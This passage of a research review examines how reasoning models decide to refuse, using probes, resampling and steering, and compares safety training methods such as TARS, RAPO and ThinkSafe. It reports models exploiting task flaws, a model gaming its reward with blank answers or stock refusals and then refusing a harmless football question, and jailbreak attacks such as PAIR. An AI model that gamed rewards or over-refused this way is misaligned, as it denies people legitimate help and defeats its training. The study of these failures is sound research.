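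The choice of which settings to compare can even reverse the conclusion. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often six models exploited flaws in a task instead of doing it as intended. All six did so more often at high effort than at low, though for three the difference was within the margin of error. But the two Claude models exploited flaws at least as often with no reasoning as at any other setting. For those two, comparing high effort with low would suggest that thinking makes behavior worse, while comparing high effort with none would suggest that it helps or makes no difference.

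## Whether the decision to refuse is made before the thinking

Longer thinking can do little for safety if the model has in effect decided whether to help before it starts thinking. Ri and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). They could predict most refusals from the model's internal state at the first thinking token. This is good evidence that the outcome is usually predictable that early, but much weaker evidence that the thinking has no effect. Other experiments show that the thinking determines the outcome on some requests.

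### Predicting a refusal from the first thinking token

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a model's hidden state as its input. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of refusal = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe this simple can't compute from scratch whether a request is harmful. If it predicts refusals well, the hidden state must already contain the information needed to predict them, in an easily readable form.

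Ri and colleagues ran each model on 2,500 harmful and 6,750 benign requests and labelled every final answer as a refusal or not. They trained a probe to predict this label from the final-layer hidden state of the first thinking token, then tested it on requests left out of its training. Their main score was AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95 when tested separately on harmful and benign requests, so they did more than distinguish harmful requests from benign ones.

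A probe given only the text of the first token did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60. A likely reason, reported in *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 nearly always open with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. The hidden state behind that word still differs between requests the model refuses and those it answers.

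Ri and colleagues also trained probes at earlier positions, while the model was still reading. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near its end.

Part of the probe's success may come from recognising the type of request. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the benign requests in the OR-Bench test set but only 3% of those in CoCoNot. A probe that recognised only which of the three main benign sets a request came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.67 for this model. The actual probe's 0.84 is well above that, so it detects finer differences between requests, but these could be differences in subject rather than signs of a decision to refuse.

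The predictions are also less accurate than their AUROC suggests. When Ri and colleagues turned the probabilities into yes-or-no predictions, the probes were right 76–88% of the time, averaged over refused and answered requests.

Ri and colleagues count any compliance with a harmful request as a failure. By that standard, Qwen3-8B failed on 85.7% of WildJailbreak requests. Yang and colleagues, whose judge looked for unsafe content, reported a rate of 39.8% for the same model on WildJailbreak. Many of the replies that Ri and colleagues count as failures are therefore probably harmless and play along with the scenario. Their probe predicts whether the model will refuse, so it wouldn't detect thinking that makes a reply safer without turning it into a refusal.

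### Three tests of the thinking itself

Ri and colleagues then tested how much the trace adds. They sampled eight traces for each request, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. If q is the share of those eight answers that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

4q(1 − q)

averaged over the traces. It is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With seven refusals and one compliance, q is 0.875 and the measure is 4 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.44. At the 20% cut, the average was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace.

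Even with an average below 0.2, more than a fifth of the traces could still be completely undecided if the rest were unanimous, because eight answers decided by coin tosses would score 0.875 on average.

The formula also compares answers only within the same cut. If the model answers directly from the shortened trace, all eight answers could be refusals at 20% and all eight compliances at 100%. The measure would be zero both times, even though the later thinking had reversed the decision. Ri and colleagues did find some change in refusal rates when they varied the thinking budget. More thinking tended to raise compliance in three models and refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

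The second test looked at individual sentences. For 500 requests, half harmful and half benign, the researchers sampled four traces each and had three frontier models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither way. Only 15–34% of traces contained a change of stance. For each change, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it and sampled 100 answers from each cut. Depending on the model, 71–92% of the changes had no significant effect on the refusal rate. About three-quarters of the changes came at points where at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The changes that did have an effect nearly always pushed the answer in the direction the sentence suggested.

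With 100 answers on each side, this test misses modest effects. For example, a rise from 50 refusals to 60 wouldn't be significant. The test also examines only changes of stance, so it misses cases where the opening sentence sets the course of the whole trace and nothing later contradicts it.

The third test compared 32 answers to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off. Between 70% and 97% of requests had the same majority label in both modes. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3 and Phi-4 shifted towards complying with both harmful and benign requests, while GPT-OSS-20B shifted towards refusing both. No model both complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer benign ones.

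This result is stronger evidence against the value of thinking than against its influence. In the group of requests where thinking mattered most, it reversed the majority answer for about 30%, so it did affect the models' decisions. But the gains on one kind of request came with losses on the other.

### Why a predictable outcome can still depend on the thinking

A probe might predict a refusal before the model starts thinking even if the thinking decides the outcome, just as we can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner before they play the moves that decide the game. The probe might be detecting the kind of request that usually leads the model's thinking to a refusal. Its success wouldn't show that the model could refuse without the thinking.

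*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports a case in which a model's answer was predictable before it reasoned but often still depended on the reasoning. The researchers tested ordinary chat models that reasoned step by step on yes-or-no questions. When Gemma 2 9B judged whether sentences about sport were plausible, a probe predicted its answer before any reasoning with an AUROC of 0.956, higher than any of Ri and colleagues' separate scores. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots in 50 cases the model had got right, it changed its answer in 52% of them. Reasoning also raised its accuracy on these questions from 78% to 89%.

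That was the most extreme of the 20 combinations of model and task. In 18 of them, removing the reasoning changed at most a fifth of the answers, so when an answer can be predicted early, the model often doesn't need the reasoning. Probes did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most.

Mathematics gives another reason not to assume that thinking is useless once its outcome can be predicted. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tracked how early in a trace their classifiers could predict a wrong or harmful answer. Predictions of mathematical errors were close to their best after 5% of the trace, but that doesn't make the other 95% of the model's mathematical thinking useless. Predictions of harm improved more gradually and became reliable later in the trace, which fits poorly with a decision fixed at the start. This comparison is only rough, because the same share of a trace can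 mean very different numbers of tokens in the two kinds of trace.

Their classifiers that read a single token averaged an AUROC of only 0.72 for harmful answers, compared with 0.925 for those that combined the strongest signals across many tokens. Most of the apparent conflict with the first-token probe disappears when the training data match. When trained on Qwen3-8B's own responses, the single-token version reached 0.87, within the range that Ri and colleagues found. The two results still aren't a direct check on each other, because this classifier read a different token and predicted harm instead of refusal.

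To test directly whether the reasoning trace affects refusal, researchers have to hold the request fixed and change the trace. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) did this in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* with 2,446 harmful and borderline requests. They sampled five traces per request and five answers per trace, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the model had decided before thinking, answers from the same trace should be no more alike than answers to the same request from different traces. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

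| Model | All answers to a request | Answers from the same trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

The first three reductions are weaker evidence than they look, because splitting answers into small groups lowers this measure by itself. Suppose one answer in 25 complied by chance. The standard deviation would be 0.196 over all 25 answers but would average 0.08 within the five groups, a 59% reduction even though the trace had no effect. This grouping effect can't explain the 93% reduction for GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers were almost completely determined once the trace was fixed.

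Individual requests give clearer evidence. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B was asked which phrases might unintentionally trigger thoughts of suicide, a question a counsellor or a bully might ask. Two of its five traces led to full answers every time and the other three led to refusals every time, so the request alone did not determine whether the model refused. The model's overall spread is low enough that at most about one request in ten can have divided its answers this evenly.

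Yamaguchi and colleagues also located the points in the trace where the decision turned. For each of two models, they chose 32 requests where the trace affected the outcome, and regenerated the rest of the trace from successive sentences. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome often depended on the first sentence alone. The model tended to refuse when that sentence described the request as something another person was asking, and to comply when it took up the request as the model's own task, even though the wording was otherwise almost the same. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed gradually over the trace. GPT-OSS-20B was trained to reason about safety policies, whereas R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned by imitating another model's traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that this difference in training contributed, but the comparison can't confirm it because the models also differ in size.

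These results are compatible with most of what Ri and colleagues measured. A model should decide early on a clear request, and Ri and colleagues point out that doing so is not a fault. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on ordinary questions in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The final answer became readable early on questions that needed only recall, while on hard science questions the models worked out the answer as they reasoned.

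The decision to call a tool also shows up early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict, before any thinking, whether two small reasoning models would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9. They then pushed the hidden states along the direction that separated calling a tool from not calling one. The strongest push towards calling a tool changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions on one benchmark with thinking on, but only 29% with thinking off. The early state evidently influences the decision, and thinking amplified that influence. Since the researchers kept pushing while the model thought, their test doesn't isolate what was already decided before thinking began.

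### Noticing harm and deciding to refuse

An early signal may also show that a model has noticed danger but not yet decided how to respond. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a small study of medical models, reports signs of concern while the model was still reading in 11 of 14 unsafe clinical requests that it refused, and in none of 20 benign ones. Signs of refusal appeared at that stage in only 5 of the 14 unsafe requests, but in all 14 once the model began to answer. In six other cases, the model showed the same concern but complied.

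Two studies of R1-distilled models disagree about when the refusal signal disappears. Yang and colleagues used directions in the hidden states linked to refusal to compare these models with ordinary chat models from the same families. The signal was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they read harmful requests, but it dropped sharply in the reasoning models at the first generated token. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, studied some of the same models and found that the signal stayed high during the thinking until it collapsed in the last few tokens before the answer.

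The two groups probably measured different things. Yin and colleagues trained their probe to separate refusals of harmful requests from normal replies to ordinary conversations. Such a probe could learn to detect a dangerous subject, which stays present as long as the model is thinking about it. If so, their plateau shows continued recognition of harm more than a continued intention to refuse.

Yin and colleagues traced the late collapse, at the end of the thinking, to a few attention heads, which draw information from earlier tokens. Disabling 3% of these heads cut harmful-response rates to below 10% in poorly aligned models. Cutting the thinking short also increased refusals. At least in these models, something that happens after the thinking begins can turn a likely refusal into compliance.

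### Changing the first few steps

If the opening of a trace determines how the rest goes, a small change there should have a large effect. Yang and colleagues forced R1 models to begin their thinking with a safety-related token such as "Safety". On StrongREJECT, this cut the harmful-response rate from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama version and from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. They then trained an artificial token for the same position, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, which reduced the rates to 2% and 5% respectively. The benefit depended on the token's position, since an artificial token trained in the same way but placed before the user's request made both models less safe than they had been without it.

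*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar idea on models that accept images. Its method, SafeThink, uses a separate model to score each reasoning step for safety. When a step scores too low, SafeThink rejects it and inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" before the model tries again. On one set of attacks, SafeThink cut the harmful-response rate of the model R1-Onevision from 69% to 6%. The researchers also varied how long SafeThink could intervene in three of the models, and allowing it only in the first one to three steps gave most of the benefit.

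This shows that early correction is sufficient, but not that later correction would fail. The researchers started each intervention at the first step and lengthened it from there, so they didn't test a correction made only in the middle or at the end. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) provides evidence that traces seldom recover on their own. It examined four models on 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak requests and found that the models' reasoning mostly stayed safe, but when it became harmful, the final answer tended to become more harmful too.

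In Ghosal and colleagues' tests, the content of the correction mattered more than the extra computation. Adding "Wait, think again" did little, while phrases that mentioned safety worked. Sampling up to 20 alternatives for the next step and keeping the safest also failed to reach their safety threshold, because models under attack almost never produced a safe step without such a phrase. Two samples were enough to reach the threshold once the phrase was added.

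The drawback of early steering is over-refusal. SafeThink left one model's accuracy on visual mathematics almost unchanged, at 65.0% compared with 65.2%, but this is a weak test of over-refusal because mathematics problems give a model little reason to refuse. Two of the other studies measured over-refusal. Yang and colleagues steered with their trained token, and Ri and colleagues opened the thinking with a short sentence about putting safety first. In the table, Yang and colleagues' harmful-response rates are for WildJailbreak and their over-refusal rates are for XSTest. Ri and colleagues again count any compliance as harmful.

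| Model | Study | Harmful-response rate, before | After | Over-refusal rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yang and colleagues | 50.8% | 23.2% | 5.2% | 11.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yang and colleagues | 52.7% | 24.9% | 13.2% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yang and colleagues | 39.8% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ri and colleagues | 86.9% | 68.2% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
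| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Ri and colleagues | 70.6% | 30.7% | 21.2% | 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Ri and colleagues | 47.3% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Ri and colleagues | 26.5% | 22.5% | 44.9% | 48.8% |

Over-refusal rose in every row. Ri and colleagues see such defences as mostly moving models towards refusal. Phi-4 did worse than that description implies, because its two error rates afterwards add up to 104%, while refusing at random would give 100%. In the other six rows the sum fell, by as much as 21 points but by only 0.1 for GPT-OSS-20B. Except in GPT-OSS-20B, part of the benefit in those rows may therefore be a real gain in telling requests apart. Ri and colleagues also found that the safety sentence made changes of stance rarer in all four models, so any improvement didn't come from the models reconsidering more often. They were similarly sceptical of methods that train models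 to reason about safety.

### Where further thinking is wasted

If a model writes 1,000 thinking tokens but decides whether to refuse after 200, the remaining 800 cost about 3.2 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's output price and do not improve safety. They may still improve the answer if the model is going to help, but they can improve little if it is going to refuse.

A developer could save some of this computation by stopping the reasoning once a probe shows that the model's decision is settled. Boppana and colleagues did this on ordinary questions and cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on a general-knowledge exam and by 30% on hard science questions, with similar accuracy. On dangerous requests, the same rule would save tokens but would not correct wrong decisions. Qwen3-8B's answers largely agreed after a fifth of the trace, making its outcomes among the most settled, yet it complied with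 87% of the harmful requests.

A developer might make better use of computation by sampling several openings instead of one long trace. Five traces cut off at 20% use about as many thinking tokens as one complete trace. On the question about suicide, five separate traces would have shown that GPT-OSS-20B was divided, which repeated sampling from a single trace could not show. The developer could then have the model think further, or ask the user for more context, only when the openings disagree. None of these studies tests such a rule. Resampling failed in Ghosal and colleagues' study, which suggests that the rule would do little against strong attacks, where nearly every opening may be unsafe.

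The evidence for early decisions comes mainly from small open models. Ri and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, where the hidden states for refused and answered requests were far apart at the start of the thinking, closer together in the middle and far apart again at the end. But they didn't repeat the resampling or stance tests on that model. Boppana and colleagues studied much larger models, but those models were answering exam questions. Only the developers of closed models could run the same tests on them, because outsiders can't access the hidden states.

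The choice of requests is a more serious limit. Ri and colleagues picked sets of harmful requests on which models still often fail, but each request states its goal, even if disguised, in one fairly short text. When the harm was scattered in fragments through a long text, more reasoning effort made GPT-OSS-20B, which is also one of Ri and colleagues' four models, much safer. A model can't decide to refuse a harmful request before it has pieced the harm together, so a first-token probe should do much worse on those requests. If it did just as well, that would be far stronger evidence than any probe result so far that the model recognises the harm before it starts to think.

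## Training models to match their thinking to risk

Safety training can greatly reduce a reasoning model's harmful answers, but there is little evidence that it works by matching the amount of thinking to the risk. Two published methods, TARS (2025) and RAPO (2026), are designed to produce this match, and RAPO's designers report very large gains with a moderate rise in over-refusal. When Ri and colleagues retrained four models with RAPO, over-refusal rose by 15 to 29 percentage points, and two of the models also became more likely to help with harmful requests.

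### Learning a written policy

Both methods build on deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, developers give a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policies, then collect its thinking trace and answer. They then train a model to produce the same trace and answer from the request alone, so it has to recall the policies itself. OpenAI trained the model that had written the traces, whereas many later projects use a stronger model to teach a weaker one. After this training, reinforcement learning makes the model's highly scored responses more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits deliberative alignment as the first method to align reasoning models with curated traces, and reports that it outperformed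 earlier methods.

This procedure doesn't set how long the model should think about a request. Outsiders couldn't copy it exactly because OpenAI kept the details of its training private. *STAR-1* (2025) therefore introduced its own policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and used them to build 1,000 training examples.

### TARS: separate rewards for safety and helpfulness

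Kim and colleagues designed TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety) as an open training recipe. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with no thinking mode.

Kim and colleagues began with light fine-tuning on about 3,600 responses that DeepSeek-R1 had written to 1,000 harmful prompts. Some of these responses were unsafe, but that mattered little because this stage was only meant to teach the model what reasoning about safety looks like. They deliberately kept it short. A more intensively fine-tuned version produced less varied responses, which gave reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to choose from, and it ended with a worse balance between safety and refusals.

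Next they assembled 2,000 prompts for reinforcement learning and varied the harmful share from 10% to 90% across runs. Half of the remaining prompts were ordinary instructions, and the rest were harmless prompts that look toxic, which Kim and colleagues call ambiguous.

During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training favoured those that earned more than the others. The reward was

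harmful prompt: f × (1 if s < 0.1, otherwise 1 − s)

harmless prompt: f × h

Here f is 1 if the response has a properly marked thinking trace and 0 if it doesn't. A moderation tool scores the answer from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm, and s is the highest of those scores. A separate model supplies h, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer does what the user asked. An answer to a harmful prompt therefore earns 1 if s is 0.05 and 0.6 if s is 0.4.

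The harmless prompts were essential. In early runs with harmful prompts alone, the model could get the full reward with a stock refusal, an irrelevant remark or a blank answer, so it gained nothing by working out what the user wanted. The reward soon levelled off near its maximum and the responses became much shorter. The model then began refusing harmless requests too. When Kim and colleagues asked it "How do I shoot a goal in football?", it reasoned that instructions might lead to someone getting hurt, and declined to explain.

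Adding harmless prompts discourages refusal, because refusing them earns a low h. A version trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts thought longer about the football question and answered it. As the share of harmful prompts rose, the models became safer but refused more and thought less.

### Is TARS sensitive to risk or to topic?

The TARS reward does not depend on the length of the thinking, so the model could learn to vary that length only if longer thinking led to better answers on some prompts. Kim and colleagues used requests from SORRY-Bench to look for such variation in the version trained on the equal mix.

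| Topic | Thinking tokens | Answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 290 | 165 |
| Help with crimes | 306 | 249 |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 |
| Potentially unqualified advice | 457 | 609 |

They read this as adaptation, with the model thinking little about clear-cut harm and more about confusing cases. The order fits that reading, but answers lengthen in the same order. From the top of the table to the bottom, answers become 3.7 times as long, while thinking grows by only 58%. A model that gives legal or medical advice has much more to plan than one that refuses to write hate speech. In one of their examples, a user wanted to remove a car's driver-assistance system, and part of the model's reasoning was about what the user might need, such as customisation, which is useful to consider but isn't about risk.

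The averages by topic therefore show that thinking length varies with topic, and perhaps with whether the model is going to help. To show that it varies with risk, Kim and colleagues would have to vary the danger or ambiguity of requests within a topic, for example by comparing an open request for a hateful speech with a historian's question about one. They would also need to measure the same lengths before reinforcement learning, since the model may already have thought longer about advice than about hate speech.

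TARS improved the balance between safety and over-refusal, whatever the reason for the different lengths. It did better than the same reinforcement learning without thinking traces, so the thinking helped. But reinforcement learning without thinking did better than training a model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's thinking traces, so the training method mattered at least as much. TARS also left harmful and harmless prompts further apart in the model's hidden states before any thinking began. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model recognizing harmful requests better at the start, which requires no extra test-time computation. This would fit the finding that refusals are largely predictable at the first thinking token.

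### RAPO: a reward for the right amount of safety thinking

Wei and colleagues concluded from their theorem and their measurements of Qwen3-1.7B that models write too little safety reasoning for complex attacks. They designed RAPO (Risk-Aware Preference Optimization) to train models to write more of it for more complex requests, by making the amount of safety reasoning part of the reward.

RAPO first teaches the model to begin its thinking with a paragraph only about safety. Wei and colleagues gave the model 400 harmful and 400 benign prompts and told it to match the paragraph's length to the prompt's grade, with two or three sentences for an explicit request, four to six for an indirect one and at least eight for a complex one. The model then continued its thinking and answered, and they fine-tuned it on the results. Putting the safety paragraph first makes it easy for a judge to find and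 makes the model less likely to write something harmful before it has considered the risk.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, a judge rates the prompt's complexity and then scores the safety paragraph. The paragraph gets 1 if its length and depth suit the prompt, 0 if there is too little or too much, and −1 if it contains anything other than safety analysis. The answer gets a separate score, which is 1 for refusing a harmful request or helping with a benign one and −1 for the opposite. The decision to help or refuse therefore affects the total more than the amount of thinking does. On a harmful request, the model gets 2 if it refuses after a suitable paragraph, 1 if it refuses after one that is too short, and 0 if it complies after a suitable one.

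The judge's instructions rely heavily on counting sentences. A one-sentence question belongs to the lowest level "whether safe or harmful", two or three sentences suggest the middle level, and longer prompts belong to the top. A suitable paragraph of safety thinking has two to four sentences at the lowest level, five to eight at the middle, and more than eight at the top. A one-line question about making a nerve agent should therefore get the least safety thinking, and a five-sentence request for a bedtime story the most. Brief thinking is defensible for the nerve agent question because it is easy to judge. But the reward depends on a prompt's length and complexity, which are at best a rough guide to how well any harm is hidden, and it ignores how severe that harm would be.

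Wei and colleagues also trained the same models with TARS, on RAPO's prompts:

| Model | WildJailbreak, harmful: before | TARS | RAPO | XSTest, over-refusal: before | TARS | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.7% | 44.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.9% | 26.7% | 15.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.3% | 35.3% | 7.4% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% |

These are large improvements, and general knowledge declined only slightly, with Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro falling from 63.0% to 60.3%. The comparison with TARS somewhat favours RAPO, because the judge read the thinking trace as well as the answer, and TARS rewards only the answer. RAPO also gave weaker protection against attackers who could adapt. The trained Qwen3-1.7B gave no harmful answers to the plain requests in JailbreakBench, but attacks that reworded those requests in response to its replies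 succeeded 17–19% of the time.

How much of the gain comes from matching thinking to complexity? Wei and colleagues removed parts of the method from Qwen3-1.7B:

| Version of Qwen3-1.7B | WildJailbreak, harmful |
|---|---|
| Original | 70.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 36.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for safety paragraph only | 34.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for answer only | 22.3% |
| Full RAPO | 15.8% |

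Fine-tuning accounts for 35 points of the 55-point fall, and the ordinary reward for good decisions accounts for another 14. The reward for a suitable amount of safety thinking adds the last 6 or 7, and it has almost no effect on its own. The fine-tuning examples also had graded lengths, so matching thinking to risk may have contributed there too. But those examples taught the model to consider safety before anything else, and no version of the experiment separates the two effects.

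The judge's ratings at the end of training are another reason for doubt. It rated only 39% of Qwen3-8B's safety paragraphs as suitable and 54% as too slight. For Qwen3-1.7B, 76% were too slight. These models had become much safer, but most of their safety paragraphs still failed the standard that RAPO was training them to meet. The judge rated 78% of the distilled model's paragraphs as suitable, but each model served as its own judge, so the figures may partly reflect how strict each one was. Wei and colleagues don't report how long the trained models' safety paragraphs were for each grade of request, which would directly test whether RAPO works as intended.

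### ThinkSafe: learning from the model's own refusals

ThinkSafe trains a model on its own responses, without matching the amount of thinking to risk. Lee and colleagues, who developed the method, start from the idea that a model which complies with a harmful request can often still identify it as harmful. To draw on that ability, they add an instruction to refuse. They use a guard model to discard unsafe responses, then train the model on its own refusals without the instruction. The rest of the training data is the model's ordinary answers to benign prompts.

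The instruction solves a sampling problem. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving it out and keeping a prompt only if five ordinary responses were all safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time is then kept with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so nearly all the kept prompts are ones the model already handles well. Training on them didn't make Qwen3-8B safer.

Their reason for avoiding a stronger teacher is that its responses pull the model away from its own way of reasoning. Let p be the model's original distribution of responses, α the probability that the guard accepts one, and p⁺ the distribution of accepted responses. For any other distribution r made up only of accepted responses,

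KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the same for every r, and the second is zero only if r equals p⁺. The model's own accepted responses are therefore the safe training data that change it least. This applies exactly to the benign half of ThinkSafe's data. On harmful prompts the refusal instruction alters the distribution, and Lee and colleagues can only bound the difference. A small distance also doesn't guarantee better reasoning or safety after training.

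ThinkSafe reports cutting Qwen3-8B's harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak from 38.4% to 7.4%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%. RAPO also reached 7.4% on WildJailbreak, with more over-refusal on XSTest, though the two papers used different judges. Since ThinkSafe does about as well while ignoring the complexity of the request, matching thinking to complexity is probably not the main source of safety. The thinking itself still seems to matter. Removing the reasoning traces from the training refusals hurt R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger Qwen3 models, though the smallest Qwen3 model improved slightly. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average of its three harmful-response rates and its over-refusal rate rose from 19% to 34%.

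### The re-test

Ri and colleagues retrained four models with RAPO and measured both error rates on harder requests.

| Model | Compliance with harmful requests: before | After RAPO | Over-refusal: before | After RAPO | Change in sum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 34.7% | 6.0% | 35.0% | −23 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 49.9% | −24 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 55.4% | 38.5% | 53.4% | +23 |
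| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% | +40 |

Ri and colleagues conclude that such training mostly replaces one kind of error with the other. This slightly understates RAPO's results for Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3. By the signal-detection measure, which separates better judgement from greater caution, the distance between harmful and benign requests grew from 0.43 to 0.78 standard deviations in Qwen3-8B and from 0.26 to 0.93 in Olmo-3. Both models got somewhat better at telling requests apart, although one refused a third of these benign requests and the other refused half, which a developer might find unacceptable. The other two models did worse than the conclusion suggests, because after RAPO they refused benign requests more often than harmful ones. Phi-4 refused 53% of the benign requests and 45% of the harmful ones, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 68% and 56%.

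ThinkSafe had a similar effect on Qwen3-8B, where compliance with harmful requests fell to 30.9% and over-refusal rose to 44.6%. It changed little on Phi-4. Training GPT-OSS-20B on the thousand STAR-1 examples, whose reasoning traces were written by another model, instead lowered over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% and raised compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7%. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies, and the STAR-1 examples apparently undid much of that training.

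### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between results on harmful requests comes from what each group counts as a failure. Lee and colleagues counted only harmful answers and measured a 38% failure rate for the original Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak. Wei and colleagues also counted harmful thinking traces and got 62%, while Ri and colleagues counted every reply that wasn't a refusal and got 86%.

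The request sets differ too, but that explains less of the gap. Ri and colleagues added 500 requests about national security and public safety to 2,000 from WildJailbreak. If their version of Qwen3-8B had matched Wei and colleagues' 7.4% on WildJailbreak and complied with every added request, its overall rate would have been about 26%, still well below the 34.7% that Ri and colleagues found.

For over-refusal, the choice of requests matters much more. Wei's and Lee's teams both used XSTest, which is easy for current models, while Ri's team chose benign requests designed to provoke refusals. Before any extra training, GPT-OSS-20B refused 8% of the safe requests in XSTest but 58% of those in OR-Bench's hard set. A method could therefore make a model far too cautious with borderline requests and hardly change its XSTest score. The re-test doesn't report the retrained models' XSTest scores, which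 would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of requests.

Ri and colleagues also ran 3 passes of reinforcement learning, while Wei and colleagues ran 10. They had to adapt RAPO to Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20B, which mark their thinking differently or sometimes fail to end it. In the adapted examples, the thinking apparently ended right after the safety paragraph, whereas the original method lets the model go on to think about the task. Ri and colleagues say the adaptation preserves RAPO's intent, but RAPO failed only on these two models, so the adaptation may have partly caused the failure. They didn't re-test TARS, which trains on easier prompts from OR-Bench and might over-refuse less on the hard ones.

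Neither type of safety training tested led models to make more changes of stance that affected their answers. Models trained on their own traces, including those trained with ThinkSafe, changed stance less often while thinking, and changes that affected the answer also became rarer. Models trained on other models' traces also changed stance less often, but the number of changes that affected the answer stayed about the same.

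### The case for shorter safety thinking

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, found that training models to imitate a capable model's long reasoning traces did not make them very safe, which suggests that longer safety thinking is not the key. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on DeepSeek-R1 responses that a classifier had passed as safe. PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request repeatedly until the model complies, still succeeded 63% of the time on average.

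They traced much of the problem to what they call weak vacillation. For example, the model decides not to explain how to make a bomb, but then debates whether it can still play the detective the user asked for. The classifier passes these traces because they contain nothing harmful, and their share doubled from 33% to 66% after filtering. A model trained on them practices going along with part of a harmful request.

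Zhang and colleagues then wrote a stricter instruction that required DeepSeek-R1 to look for risks first, refuse at once if it found any, and not consider other ways to comply, even in fiction. Training on the new traces cut PAIR's success rate to 13%. The instruction corrected several faults at once, so not all of the fall comes from removing the wavering. An instruction that only reminded DeepSeek-R1 to consider safety had already cut the rate to 26%. The cleanest test used one 7-billion-parameter model and sets of 250 examples. Removing every faulty pattern except weak vacillation didn't help, but removing that too cut the success rate from 45% to 21%.

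They also varied the length of the traces. The rates below are averages over the four models.

| Training examples | Average length (tokens) | PAIR success | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | – | 76% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no special instruction | 566 | 63% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reminder about safety | 435 | 26% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, strict instruction | 397 | 13% | 7.5% |
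| GPT-4o, short reasoning | 155 | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o, checklist of harms | 176 | 7% | 9.4% |
| Fixed refusal, no reasoning | 17 | 38.5% | 4.8% |

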